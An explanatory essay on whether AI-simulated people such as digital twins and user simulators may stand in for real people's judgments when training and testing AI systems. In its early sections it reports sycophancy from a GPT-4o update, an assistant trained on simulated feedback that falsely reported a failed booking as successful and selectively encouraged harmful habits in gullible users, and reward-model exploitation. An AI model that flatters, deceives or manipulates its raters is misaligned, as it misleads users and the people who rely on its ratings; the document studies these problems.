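# Whether simulated people may legitimately stand in for real people's judgments of AI

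## How a simulated person comes to score an AI system

Developers of AI systems use human judgments both in training, where people's ratings of a system's answers shape its later behavior, and in testing, where people report how well the system serves them. Collecting these judgments is slow and expensive, and a system can change what its raters think while talking with them. Some researchers now take the judgments from models of people instead. Such a model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text, which a researcher instructs or trains to respond as some person would. A model whose output replaces a person's own judgment is a *stand-in*. Whether a stand-in may rightfully represent the person is a question for both political philosophy and machine learning.

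### Reward, and the gain from changing the rater

*Reward* is the score that training teaches a system to raise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's developers give the model a prompt and have it write responses. They rate each response using a set of reward signals, then adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some of those signals come from people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common arrangement in which developers train a *preference model* to predict what human raters would prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Developers now also train on synthetic data, but human feedback remains central.

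A rating depends on both the work and the rater, so a system can raise its ratings by doing better work or by changing the rater's mood, beliefs or desires. The gain in reward available from changing the rater is the *influence incentive*. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to define this precisely. An incentive to influence people exists when a path runs from the system's actions, through some state of the person, to the system's reward. The system doesn't need to want anything, because training reinforces whatever raised the score, and a thumbs-up doesn't show how the system got it. The incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, since a system may be too weak to influence anyone or may never discover the behaviour that would raise its reward. No recommender can addict a user in one step, as Carroll and colleagues note,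 but a capable one might do so over many steps.

OpenAI ran into a mild version of this in April 2025. An update to its GPT-4o model added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse. The tests before release had not caught the problem, partly because the users who tried the model liked it. A few expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released it.

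This kind of agreeableness is still easy to find. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for an assistant told to prioritize accuracy.

Training on user feedback can teach an assistant to manipulate its raters in subtler ways than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. The assistant learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users confided harmful habits, and only some of them would reward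 encouragement. Even when those users made up only 2% of the population, the assistant learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encourage the habit in them alone, while giving everyone else sound advice. Because the researchers wrote the gullible users into the experiment, it cannot show how common such people are, but it does show that an assistant trained on user feedback will learn to find them if they exist.

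Some evidence also comes from real users. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgments that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. Two of the four researchers are at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having taken on a false belief, which suggests that they had not noticed. It was well below average where they had acted on the assistant's word or adopted its judgments, and some expressed regret. These data are observational, and people choose which conversations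 to rate, but the ratings suggest that harmful influence does not reliably annoy people.

### Taking the judgment from someone out of reach

One way to keep a system from raising its score by influencing the person who gives it is to take the score from a judge the system has had no chance to change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) illustrates this with an envelope. If a system is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it gains nothing by influencing the writer. The same holds if the target is what she would have written an hour from now had nobody switched the system on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) develops this second version as a *counterfactual* reward, in which the system pursues the reward it predicts the user would have settled on if the system had followed some safe course of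 action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) instead changes when the judging happens. It starts from a human supervisor who assesses each action before the system carries it out, so that no action can corrupt its own assessment. Because that would be impractical, the method approximates it by collecting approval on one sampled action while the system carries out another. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which surveys such schemes, lists a further option, using a frozen model of the user's preferences.

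What a person wanted before the AI system arrived is different from what she would have come to want without it. Nobody can observe the second, so someone has to estimate it, which in practice means building a model of her.

A judge who has not dealt with the system can take three forms. A *held-out evaluator* is a real person who assesses the results. She can explain her judgments and notice things no questionnaire covered, but she must judge the effects on someone else's life. A *digital twin* is a model of one particular person, made from that person's answers, interviews or records. It is meant to give the judgment of the person affected, but it replaces her with a model. *Simulated respondents* are language models prompted to answer as described people, real or invented, and are used when the judgment belongs to a group. A set of simulated respondents treated as a survey sample is called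 a *silicon sample*.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, assembled 8.3 billion persona records, each describing a person by attributes such as age, language and tolerance for risk. A language model given one of these records acts as a simulated user who can fill in a survey, talk to a chatbot or operate an app. The team ran 18,189 trials on eight tasks, with questions such as whether a user would carry on after an assistant had failed. They used simulation to reduce cost and save time, since recruiting people can take weeks and parallel simulations return first results in hours. In a separate check, the simulated users behaved as their descriptions required in 366 of 400 trials, but this doesn't show whether real people who fit those descriptions would behave the same way. Li and colleagues also state that the collection is not designed to reconstruct identifiable people.

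### Simulators that produce the reward

A simulated person has much more influence when its opinion becomes the reward for training an AI system than when it is only used to test a product, because its approval then shapes every later version of the system. In October 2026, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues reported a full working example in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. A *user simulator* is a model that writes the human side of a conversation. Theirs also writes down what the simulated user privately thinks of the assistant and how many points the assistant deserves.

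The researchers began with a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT, which they filtered down to 135,901. The users had not recorded their thoughts or scored each reply, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, infer each user's state of mind from what that user typed next. For each user message after the first, Gemini wrote a short inner monologue, a judgment of whether the assistant had followed instructions, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral), a few words of feedback where there was any, and a rating from 1 to 5. This produced 238,636 sets of annotations. About 85% of the reactions were neutral and little more than 1% were praise, so for most messages Gemini had to infer satisfaction from the user simply continuing the conversation.

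The researchers then trained smaller models on these annotated conversations to act as simulators. At each turn, the simulator reads the conversation so far, writes the inner evaluation, and then writes the user's next message. Finally, the researchers trained an assistant against the smallest simulator. Each practice conversation opened with a real user's first message and a summary of what that user wanted. The simulator and the assistant then talked for up to three turns, and the assistant's reward was the average of the simulator's ratings. The training method, GRPO, generated eight versions of each conversation and reinforced the ones that scored better than the others.

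Naous and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,024 tasks with checklists of requirements. It met 28.8% of the requirements before training and 41.4% after. With a separate, larger model as judge and the same simulator supplying the conversation, it reached 41.1%, but this method needed more than twice the computation. With a simulator that had no special training and was only prompted to play a user and give ratings, it reached 40.5%. Training on simulated conversations therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement. The inner evaluations added about one percentage point, and doing without the judge saved the computation.

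It is less clear how far these results reflect users' satisfaction, because Gemini both wrote the ratings that taught the simulator and decided whether the trained assistant had met the checklists. Only one comparison used real users' ratings, which covered 909 conversations from *SimulatorArena* (2025). The trained simulators' ratings correlated with the users' at 0.38 to 0.40, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. These correlations were higher than those of the prompted simulators, though for the largest model the difference could be due to chance.

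This set-up does not remove the influence incentive either. Naous and colleagues wanted realism and cheaper training, and their simulator takes part in the conversation, so the assistant can influence it turn by turn. No real person is harmed during training, but anything that wins over the simulated user still counts as success. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the users whom the assistant learned to deceive were also simulated. A simulator can also be too easy to please. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who wanted a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and banner. It gave similarly positive feedback to an agent that delivered the image files and to one that delivered only prompts for making them. A stand-in removes the influence incentive only if the system can influence neither the stand-in nor the person.

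The simulators of Naous and colleagues represent users in general. In June 2026 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, moved closer to the digital twin with a method they call Turing-RL, after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine's replies from a human's. The simulator receives some of one person's past conversations or forum posts, together with a summary of that person's traits, and learns in a first stage to imitate real replies. In the second stage it writes four candidate replies to a conversation it has not seen. A large judge model compares each candidate with what the person really wrote, and gives a score *s* from 1 (the real reply looks more like the person's own) to 7 (the simulated one does). The reward is

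r = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6,

so scores above 5 earn nothing extra. Wang and colleagues added this cap because early versions had learned to look more human to the judge than the humans did, which is a sign of exploiting the judge's quirks.

Wang and colleagues then asked participants to pick the real person's reply from each pair. Participants chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time in chat and 50% of the time on Reddit, where guessing would also give 50%. Wang and colleagues advise reading these figures as broad trends, particularly for Reddit, where people found the task harder. Turing-RL produces replies but no ratings, so it does not yet score anything on a person's behalf, though combining it with a simulator that gives ratings would require no new idea. Wang and colleagues warn that such a model is well suited to impersonation, and say they intend it for studying aggregate behaviour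 rather than reproducing identifiable individuals.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

Correlations with human ratings and rates of fooling a reader are both evidence about *fidelity*, which is how closely a stand-in's answers match those of the person or group it represents. *Legitimacy* is the right of a judgment to count for or against the people it concerns. Even if a forecaster could predict a citizen's vote without ever being wrong, the forecast would not be a ballot, and an official who counted it as one would wrong her even though the totals came out the same. A vote that someone casts on a whim and later regrets still counts in full.

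Some uses of simulated people don't need legitimacy. A developer who runs a thousand simulated shoppers through a website to find a broken button isn't claiming to speak for anyone, and a poor simulation only wastes some effort. Legitimacy matters when the output determines what counts as serving someone well. Accuracy may then be necessary for legitimacy, since few people would accept being represented by an inaccurate model of them, but it is much less clear that accuracy would be enough.

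### The retired teacher

The following invented case also appears in later arguments. A retired teacher lets an AI assistant manage her days for a year. Beforehand, she gives a long interview about how she wants to live, and the developers make a digital twin from her answers. She asks for full weeks, with former colleagues, a choir and an evening class. Over the year, her calendar empties. At the end, the twin receives a record of the year and scores the assistant 4 out of 10, while the teacher scores it 8.

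The calendar would look much the same under either of two explanations. The assistant may have found that quiet days brought steadier ratings than outings, which sometimes disappoint, and talked her out of the choir one week at a time. Or she may have discovered, after decades of living by a school timetable, that she likes an empty morning, which she could not have known when she gave the interview.

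She gave her 8 after living through the year, which her twin did not, but the assistant also had that year to influence her. If it misled her, the feedback data of Sharma and colleagues suggest that she might approve without noticing. The twin's 4 is based on an interview that the assistant could not influence, but that interview records her only as she was then. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's initial state is a poor baseline for harm, because people change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better. A held-out evaluator or a silicon sample of retired teachers could use the same interview, but neither would be her.

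The developers want to train next year's version on one of these numbers and have to decide whose should count. If they use the 8, they reinforce whatever produced it. If they use the 4, the assistant learns to serve the woman as she was when she gave the interview, regardless of what she has learned since.

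## The case for letting a faithful model judge in a person's place

The developers want to use the retired teacher's rating to shape next year's assistant. If her twin gives the rating she would have given, they will train the same assistant whether or not they ask her, and the only difference to her is that she doesn't have to answer. On this view, a model represents someone when it gives her preferences the effect they ought to have on the decision, and it doesn't much matter who or what delivers them. The argument draws on computer science, law and social science. Most of the researchers it relies on stop short of replacing people, but their combined work makes a serious case for it.

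### Representation as an equal outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the most precise version of this case in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They treat representation as making an absent person's preferences present in a decision through a proxy, and ask when a language model is a good enough proxy.

Jarrett and colleagues propose judging a model that represents a person by the outcome of the whole process, rather than by whether it is a perfect copy that says whatever the person would say in every situation, with the same probability. They think the perfect-copy standard is too strict, because a representative who makes the person's objection in different words has still made the objection. They also think it is too loose, because it checks each reply separately, and small errors can build on one another over several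 rounds of discussion.

Let *R* stand for the way the real participants behave, and *M* for the way the group behaves once models have replaced one or more of them. A *mechanism*, τ, is any procedure that turns what the participants say or do into an outcome ω, such as a voting rule or a mediator who drafts a joint statement. A payoff function *Q* lists how much each participant gets from each outcome. People and procedures are partly unpredictable, so the comparison uses expected payoffs, written E. The gap between the two groups is then

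gap(*R*, *M*) = max L( E[*Q*(ω) | *R*, τ], E[*Q*(ω) | *M*, τ] ),

where L measures how far apart the two lists of payoffs are. The maximum runs over a class of mechanisms and a class of payoff functions, so a model has to do well in the worst case within those classes. It represents the participants perfectly when the gap is zero.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that every exact copy passes this test and that some models pass without being copies. For example, if neither the procedure nor the payoffs depend on a person's style, the model can write in any style. Two differently worded joint statements also count as equivalent if each participant would be equally content with either.

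### Five voters and one dissenter

Suppose five neighbours vote simultaneously, by majority rule, on whether to let an AI system run the heating in their building. Four are in favour. The fifth, Ana, is against, but she is away and her digital twin mistakenly votes in favour on her behalf. The count is 5 to 0 instead of 4 to 1, but the building adopts the system either way and everyone's payoff is the same. The payoff gap is therefore zero, so by this measure the twin is a perfect representative, even though it voted against Ana's wishes.

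The definition allows this because it requires the same outcome only for the votes the other four actually cast. Requiring the same outcome however they voted would be much stricter. Ana's vote decides the outcome when the other four split evenly, so the twin would have to vote against the system in that case. Since it can't see the other ballots, it would have to vote against the system every time, just as Ana would. Without that requirement, a bad twin can go unnoticed for a long time. If the other four each voted by coin toss, they would split evenly in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, so a twin that always voted the wrong way would still leave the result unchanged 62.5% of the time.

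What the definition does vary is the procedure. Whether Ana's twin passes depends on which voting rules the researcher includes in the class:

| Rule | Ana votes (4 to 1) | Her twin votes (5 to 0) | Same expected outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Adopted | Adopted | Yes |
| Unanimity | Rejected | Adopted | No |
| One ballot drawn at random | Adopted with probability 0.8 | Adopted for certain | No |

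The twin fails if the class includes either of the last two rules. It can also fail under majority rule if the outcome includes the published count and the payoffs may depend on that count. Ana might reasonably care about the count, since a recorded objection can help her reopen the question next winter.

A defender of outcome equivalence can therefore protect the dissenter by choosing a wide class of rules, and for a single ballot this protection is complete. But it depends on someone making that choice. A researcher who tests a twin only under the rule a group happens to use will learn nothing about how well the twin represents people who lose.

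Large groups make the difficulty worse. Suppose the developers train next year's assistant on the average rating from 10,000 users. Replacing the teacher's own 8 with her twin's 4 moves that average by only 0.0004. Almost any stand-in for one person would pass, including one that picked numbers at random. Errors become visible again when the developers replace many people at once and the stand-ins err in the same direction.

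The teacher's case also shows that the definition needs an outside benchmark, because it takes the person's actual behaviour as given and compares the model with that. The twin's 4 is an error if the benchmark is the teacher's judgment after her year with the assistant, but it might be right if the benchmark is the judgment she would have reached without the assistant's influence, which nobody can observe.

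### Letting models write the critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tried their idea on a task called consensus-finding. In each round, three to five people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator combined the opinions into a draft statement. Each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator used the critiques to revise it. Participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques. The data came from 1,662 rounds with 2,290 people.

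The stand-ins replaced participants only in writing critiques. Jarrett and colleagues started with two language models, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and one with 30 billion. They *fine-tuned* both, training them further on a narrower set of examples. Each example contained a question, one participant's opinion on it, the draft statement, and that participant's opinions and critiques on other questions. The training raised the probability that the model assigned to the critique the participant had written. Each model can therefore represent any of the participants, using that person's writing as input. The researchers trained the models on 1,332 of the 1,662 rounds and kept the other 330, with different people and different questions, for testing.

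One participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The large fine-tuned model's output supported the draft statement and included the same warning. The small fine-tuned model's output contained only approval of the draft. The output of the large model without fine-tuning expressed doubt that the country needed the tax at all, which would have misrepresented the participant's opinion.

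The researchers had the mediator revise the drafts once with the real critiques and once with the models' critiques. They then estimated how strongly the people whose critiques they had replaced would agree with each revised statement. Estimated agreement was significantly lower when the critiques came from models without fine-tuning. Critiques from fine-tuned models lowered it little or not at all, whether they replaced one participant's critique or everyone's.

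In a second comparison, another language model judged the revised statements against those based on the real critiques. When the researchers replaced a single critique, the choice of model hardly mattered, and even the weakest came within 13% of the best possible result. When they replaced every critique, the weakest model fell 30% short. Jarrett and colleagues think this is probably because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. So Ana's problem can arise in a working system, because misrepresenting an outlier has little effect on the outcome if the procedure already ignores outliers.

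These results support a narrower claim than the definition does. The model had already read the person's opinion on the question before writing a critique, so it only had to predict their reaction to a draft, not their view from scratch. The experiment used only one mediator, so it did not test the worst case across many procedures. The estimates of agreement came from a further model, so the test of one stand-in for the participants relied on another. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest ground for calling a model representative, and they recommend checking with real people. They built the models to try out decision procedures before people use them, and they don't advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

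### People nobody can ask in time

Comparing a twin's answer with the person's own assumes that somebody could have obtained the person's answer. Often this is too slow or expensive, or the person is out of reach. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), citizens' juries and other small assemblies allow informed exchange but reach few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people in less depth. Some online platforms already reduce the work of large consultations by grouping participants by their votes on short statements. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that these platforms make little use of the reasons people give.

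Surveys have their own gaps. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that people who decline to answer differ systematically from those who agree, and that hard-to-reach groups take more time and money to include. Partly for this reason, social science has concentrated on the small minority of people who live in rich, Western, democratic countries. Anthis, Liu and colleagues estimate that simulating the data for most experiments would have cost tens of dollars in 2024.

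Public bodies run into the same problem. When the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey of public perceptions that was about 25 years old. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel blames the budget for this, citing an estimate of $65,000 per federal survey. Agencies also need approval to question ten or more people, and the approval process includes a 60-day public comment period. Private litigants can test their arguments on a mock jury, but a full one can cost $50,000 or more.

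Training an AI system makes the problem worse. In the experiments of Naous and colleagues, the simulator rated the assistant throughout its practice conversations, at a pace volunteers would struggle to match. Without a stand-in, developers may rely on their own guesses or on whoever was cheap to recruit. Someone who would otherwise have no say might prefer to be represented by an imperfect model.

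That argument is good, but it is weakest for the people it is most meant to include. In Jarrett and colleagues' tests, models did best when given a participant's own opinions and critiques on other questions, and much worse when given only demographic facts such as age, region and income. Someone whom nobody has ever reached has left no such writing, so a model standing in for her would have to rely on demographic facts. In the studies Anthis and colleagues reviewed, simulations also predicted the responses of particular groups less well than those of the population as a whole.

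Inclusion is a stronger reason to simulate people who have already given their views, like the retired teacher, than people who never have. She has given a long interview, and a twin could represent her views in hundreds of decisions that she has no time to take part in.

The same technology might make it easier to ask people directly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore has speculated that AI could help large parts of a population take part in a continuing series of citizens' assemblies. If that became practical, fewer people would be out of reach, and the inclusion argument would apply in fewer cases. Protecting a judgment from the system under evaluation would still be a separate reason to use stand-ins, even when the person is available.

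### When the question is what people in general think

Courts have relied on an imaginary person's judgment for nearly two centuries. An English court in 1837 measured a defendant's conduct against that of "a man of ordinary prudence", and judges still ask what a reasonable person would have done or understood. In one American case, a television advertisement offered prizes, including a fighter jet, for Pepsi points, and a customer claimed the jet. The judge dismissed the claim because she thought no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement for an offer. Arbel points out that the advertisement was aimed at teenagers and that the judge had no practical way under the law to find out how teenagers understood it, so she had to imagine their view. In such a case, a simulation would replace an official's guess rather than a real person's testimony.

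Arbel tested whether language models judge as ordinary people do by repeating three published experiments with eight models and nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each session with a model through a programming interface starts with no memory of any other, so Arbel could treat each one as a separate participant and assign versions of a story at random, as in a clinical trial. Asking a model directly would have been no use, because it might recite the law or say what the question seemed to invite.

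The first experiment concerned negligence. Human participants had judged a failure to take a precaution much more harshly if they heard that 90% of people take it than if they heard that 10% do, while the cost of the precaution barely affected their judgments. The models' judgments likewise depended more on what other people do than on cost, even though legal textbooks emphasise costs and benefits.

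The second experiment concerned consent. People think a lie about an important term of a deal matters more to the victim than a lie about the deal's basic nature, yet they also think the victim of the first lie consented more. Seven of the eight models reproduced both judgments. In the third experiment, all eight reproduced the common view that a court would enforce hidden fees that people find unfair.

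The models were better at identifying what mattered than at estimating how much. They exaggerated some effects and understated others. Arbel therefore recommends them for questions such as which of two warnings consumers will notice more, but advises against relying on their exact scores. He also warns that models tend to reproduce majority views and may marginalise minorities.

Arbel argues that the authority such a result should have depends on the legal standard. He sees the fewest problems of legitimacy with descriptive standards, such as whether an advertisement would mislead an ordinary consumer, because they depend on what people think. Normative standards depend on what people ought to do, so a judge may overrule popular opinion. Many standards, including negligence, mix the two. In every case, he wants judges to use the models as they use a dictionary, to inform a ruling without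 dictating it. A judge who departs from what ordinary people seem to think would then have to say so and explain why.

Although accuracy does not generally make a simulated judgment legitimate, it does when the question is only what people in general think, because no particular person is denied a say. Whether a chatbot's reply would mislead an ordinary user seems to be such a question. But when the developers ask how the retired teacher's year went, they are asking for her assessment of her own life, which even a perfect estimate of what retired teachers generally think would not provide.

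Social scientists mostly want general estimates too, so simulation is easier to defend as a research method. Anthis and colleagues identify five obstacles, all of which they think researchers can overcome. Simulated people vary too little, misrepresent particular groups, and tell users what they seem to want to hear. They may also reach the same answers as people in a very different way, and they may fail on new kinds of questions.

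Some remedies conflict with how companies build assistants. Companies train assistants to be agreeable and avoid prejudice, but an accurate simulation of a prejudiced person has to express the prejudice. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking a model to predict people's answers as an outside expert would, instead of telling it to play a person. That may improve accuracy, but an expert who forecasts people's answers does not claim to speak for them.

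For now they recommend simulations for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a mistake does little harm because researchers can check promising results with real people. They expect that simulations could later support complete studies, including some that would be impossible with people, such as a trial of a large change in government policy. They have seen no one in the literature propose relying entirely on technological solutions, and they think most researchers who use simulation would reject the idea. They defend the accuracy of simulations, which a stand-in needs, but they leave open whether an accurate stand-in may take a person's place.

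### Predicting people and then asking them

Jarrett and colleagues took the mediator and data for their experiment from the Habermas Machine, an earlier Google DeepMind project that Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public deliberation. It also models its participants, but uses the models differently.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that a divided group could accept, and a second model to predict how much each member would like a given statement. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*, the system wrote 16 candidate statements and selected the one with the highest predicted average approval. The later Habermas Machine similarly predicts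 how each participant would rank the candidates and uses the predicted rankings to choose among them.

In both systems, a model's prediction of what people would say determines which statement is chosen. The Habermas Machine then shows participants the chosen statement, lets them criticise it, and shows them the revised version. If the machine has misjudged a participant's view, she can say so. This doesn't guarantee her any influence, given how the mediator treats outliers, but she knows what the group is about to say in her name. In Jarrett and colleagues' system, a stand-in replaces her at the step where she would have objected. If Ana's neighbours had used a prediction of her vote to prepare the meeting and then telephoned her, the error would not have harmed her.

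Letting a model judge in a person's place, without such a return to the person, therefore requires two premises. The first is that a model can match the judgments of the people it represents closely enough, including their judgments of AI systems unlike any they have met before. The second is that representation requires only the same outcome, so Ana has no complaint when the building adopts the system by 5 votes to 0. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) gives reason to doubt the second premise, because it argues that some of the values democratic institutions serve do not depend on their results.

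## The case for keeping models as aids, or for refusing them altogether

Some researchers would let models help to draft questions, find objections and try out options, provided that real people settle the matter. Others reject replacing people even with a perfect model, because they think a judgment's legitimacy depends on the person having taken part. These objections are easy to confuse because, at present, both groups would advise the developers of the retired teacher's assistant not to train next year's version on her twin's 4. If models improved, those who restrict them because they make mistakes would have reason to relax the restriction, but those who care about taking part would not.

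### When a model may help

Political parties hold focus groups, small moderated discussions among voters, to learn how people see an issue. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) ask when a party may use simulated voters instead. They offer strategists a decision matrix that combines the purpose of the exercise, the risk of acting on the result, and how well the simulation is grounded in evidence. The matrix also shows when a party should move to a mixed or fully human group.

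Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), advises against simulation altogether when a party wants to understand how people make sense of politics, because it loses the silences, the embarrassment and the body language. If the party wants to decide what to do, such as which message to use, his answer depends on the risk of the decision and the grounding of the simulation. Internal brainstorming carries almost no risk, but entering an alliance carries a great deal, and Novelli thinks no party should base that decision on simulated voters. The weakest form of grounding is to ask a chatbot to invent a voter. A digital twin is the most accurate but raises the most legal and computing problems. Novelli prefers a synthetic population that matches the statistics of real voters without copying any individual.

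Under these criteria, the developers could use the teacher's twin to work out what to ask her at the end of the year. Even though the twin is well grounded, it would not be a safe basis for training the next assistant, because that assistant will affect many users, who cannot get back a year they have spent with it.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, propose limits on what researchers may claim from a simulation. They ask whether simulated answers have the same average as people's answers and vary as much. In one experiment, players guessed a number, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but far fewer of them fell anywhere else. A researcher could use this result to say which guesses are popular, but not how many people make them.

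When simulated people match real people on average but vary too little, Wu and colleagues would allow claims about general patterns in a group, but they advise caution about exact proportions and distrust explanations of what any one simulated person did. When the average is wrong too, the simulation may be useless for learning about people. They also want the checks to suit the research question. Whether a protest spreads can depend on a few unusually bold people, so a study of protests has to show that its simulated people differ enough from one another.

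Researchers often skip that check. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies and found that 14 compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those nine found too little variation. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between people, and only four of these checked both the average and the variation. However, 18 of the 21 studies claimed only general patterns.

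The two sets of criteria conflict over digital twins. Novelli regards a twin as the most accurate kind of simulated voter, while Wu and colleagues trust a simulation least when it concerns one individual. Wu and colleagues reviewed studies that simulate groups, so their warning may not fully apply to a twin made from a long interview. But anyone who wants to use the twin's answer of 4 would have to show that the warning doesn't apply.

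A model can also match past behaviour closely and still fail in new circumstances. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) compares such a model to a barometer, which predicts the weather without producing it. When people have already faced a situation, a researcher can check the simulation against what happened. To predict the effect of something new, the researcher needs some reason to think that the simulation produces behaviour in a similar way to people. This is a serious problem for judgments of AI, because developers most want a stand-in's opinion of systems that nobody has used yet.

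Andrew Hundt, a robotics and deep-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Scientific American* that synthetic answers might be useful for preliminary tests if researchers replace them with human data once the real study begins (*Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*).

### How an aid becomes a decision

The main difficulty with allowing models only as aids is that people come to rely on them for more. Kevin Munger noticed this in *I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself*, about three months after ChatGPT made language models famous. Munger, a social scientist who has run many survey experiments, approved of the economist John Horton's suggestion that researchers try out experiments on a model before running them with people. But in his paper's conclusion, Horton discussed limitations as if researchers would use models for the empirical work itself. In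 another early paper, Argyle and colleagues recommended simulated respondents for exploring hypotheses before a costly human study, then said they could also be used to test theories.

The same thing happens in commercial work. *Marginal Moments*, by the polling company Ipsos, describes an experiment with AI personas during a general election campaign. Ipsos warns that the personas cannot fully replicate human decision-making and will probably add most value in early creative work. Yet its "key findings" include that four out of five personas switched their preference to a candidate from a different party after reading local candidates' statements. A campaign manager could easily take that for a fact about voters.

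A model can settle a question even when everyone calls it an aid. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali 2024, previously titled *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*) discusses governments that use a language model to summarise thousands of public comments. Officials still make the decision, but they base it on the summary. Lazar and Manuali point out that summarising, taken far enough, is itself a way of deciding, because it turns many opinions into one. They cite evidence that models capture common points well but often miss rare, informative ones. Officials might therefore never see a warning from the few people a policy would seriously harm.

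Product testing has a similar weakness. Suppose developers have 50 candidate versions of an assistant. They use simulated users to cut the list to two, then let real people choose between those. The real people never see the other 48. If the simulated ranking were unrelated to people's tastes, the version they would like best would have only a 4% chance of reaching them. A good simulator would do much better, but its mistakes would not be random. If simulated users resemble the average person too closely, the developers will tend to discard versions that suit unusual people. Hundt's rule would not help, because setting the synthetic answers aside doesn't bring back the discarded versions.

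The developers could add a few rejected versions, chosen at random, to the human trial. If people often preferred one of those, the developers would know their filter was bad. They could also let people propose changes that no version contained. A rule that keeps models as aids therefore has to cover which options people see, as well as who makes the final choice.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, has a broader worry. She told Karpas that if politicians learn from AI what the public thinks and then repeat it to the public, public opinion may form around something artificial. Human focus groups don't represent the public perfectly either, but a politician who uses one at least meets some voters.

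### Refusing even a perfect copy

Munger also objects to replacement itself. He is happy for AI to help researchers think about theory or read the literature, as long as people remain at the centre of the work. Social scientists study humans, he argues, so they can't sensibly aim to do without them. He suspects that they want to replace human participants because universities reward them for publishing, and simulated participants make papers cheaper to produce.

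Some early studies had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or reject. Munger argues that models can imitate people in this game because its designers had already reduced human behaviour to something easy to imitate. He takes the models' success as evidence that the experiment leaves out most of what people can do. He also cites a model that predicted how strong partisans voted in the 2020 American presidential election with 97% accuracy, and notes that the base rate was already 94.5%.

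The same argument applies to ratings of AI. If a developer asks only for a number from 1 to 5, a model may well supply the right one, but that is as much evidence that the form was narrow as that the model resembles the person who would have filled it in. Munger's argument doesn't show that the number is wrong, though, and by his account a developer who needs just the number loses only the chance to ask a better question.

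*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller case against replacement. Four of the eight researchers worked at Google DeepMind, where Jarrett and colleagues developed their stand-ins. The paper reviews 16 proposals for replacing human participants with language models (13 papers and technical reports, and three commercial products). Ten proposals favoured the idea, five were mixed and one was critical. These counts are weak evidence of opinion in the field, because the review left out work that discussed substitution without trying it.

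| Reason for using models | Proposals that gave it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Faster or larger studies | 14 |
| Lower costs | 8 |
| More diverse data | 8 |
| Protecting participants from harm | 6 |

Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome several practical problems. Current models invent facts and reflect the attitudes of the period their training data came from. They also produce text, while psychologists often need reaction times or facial expressions. But Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people with models conflicts with three values, however much the models improve.

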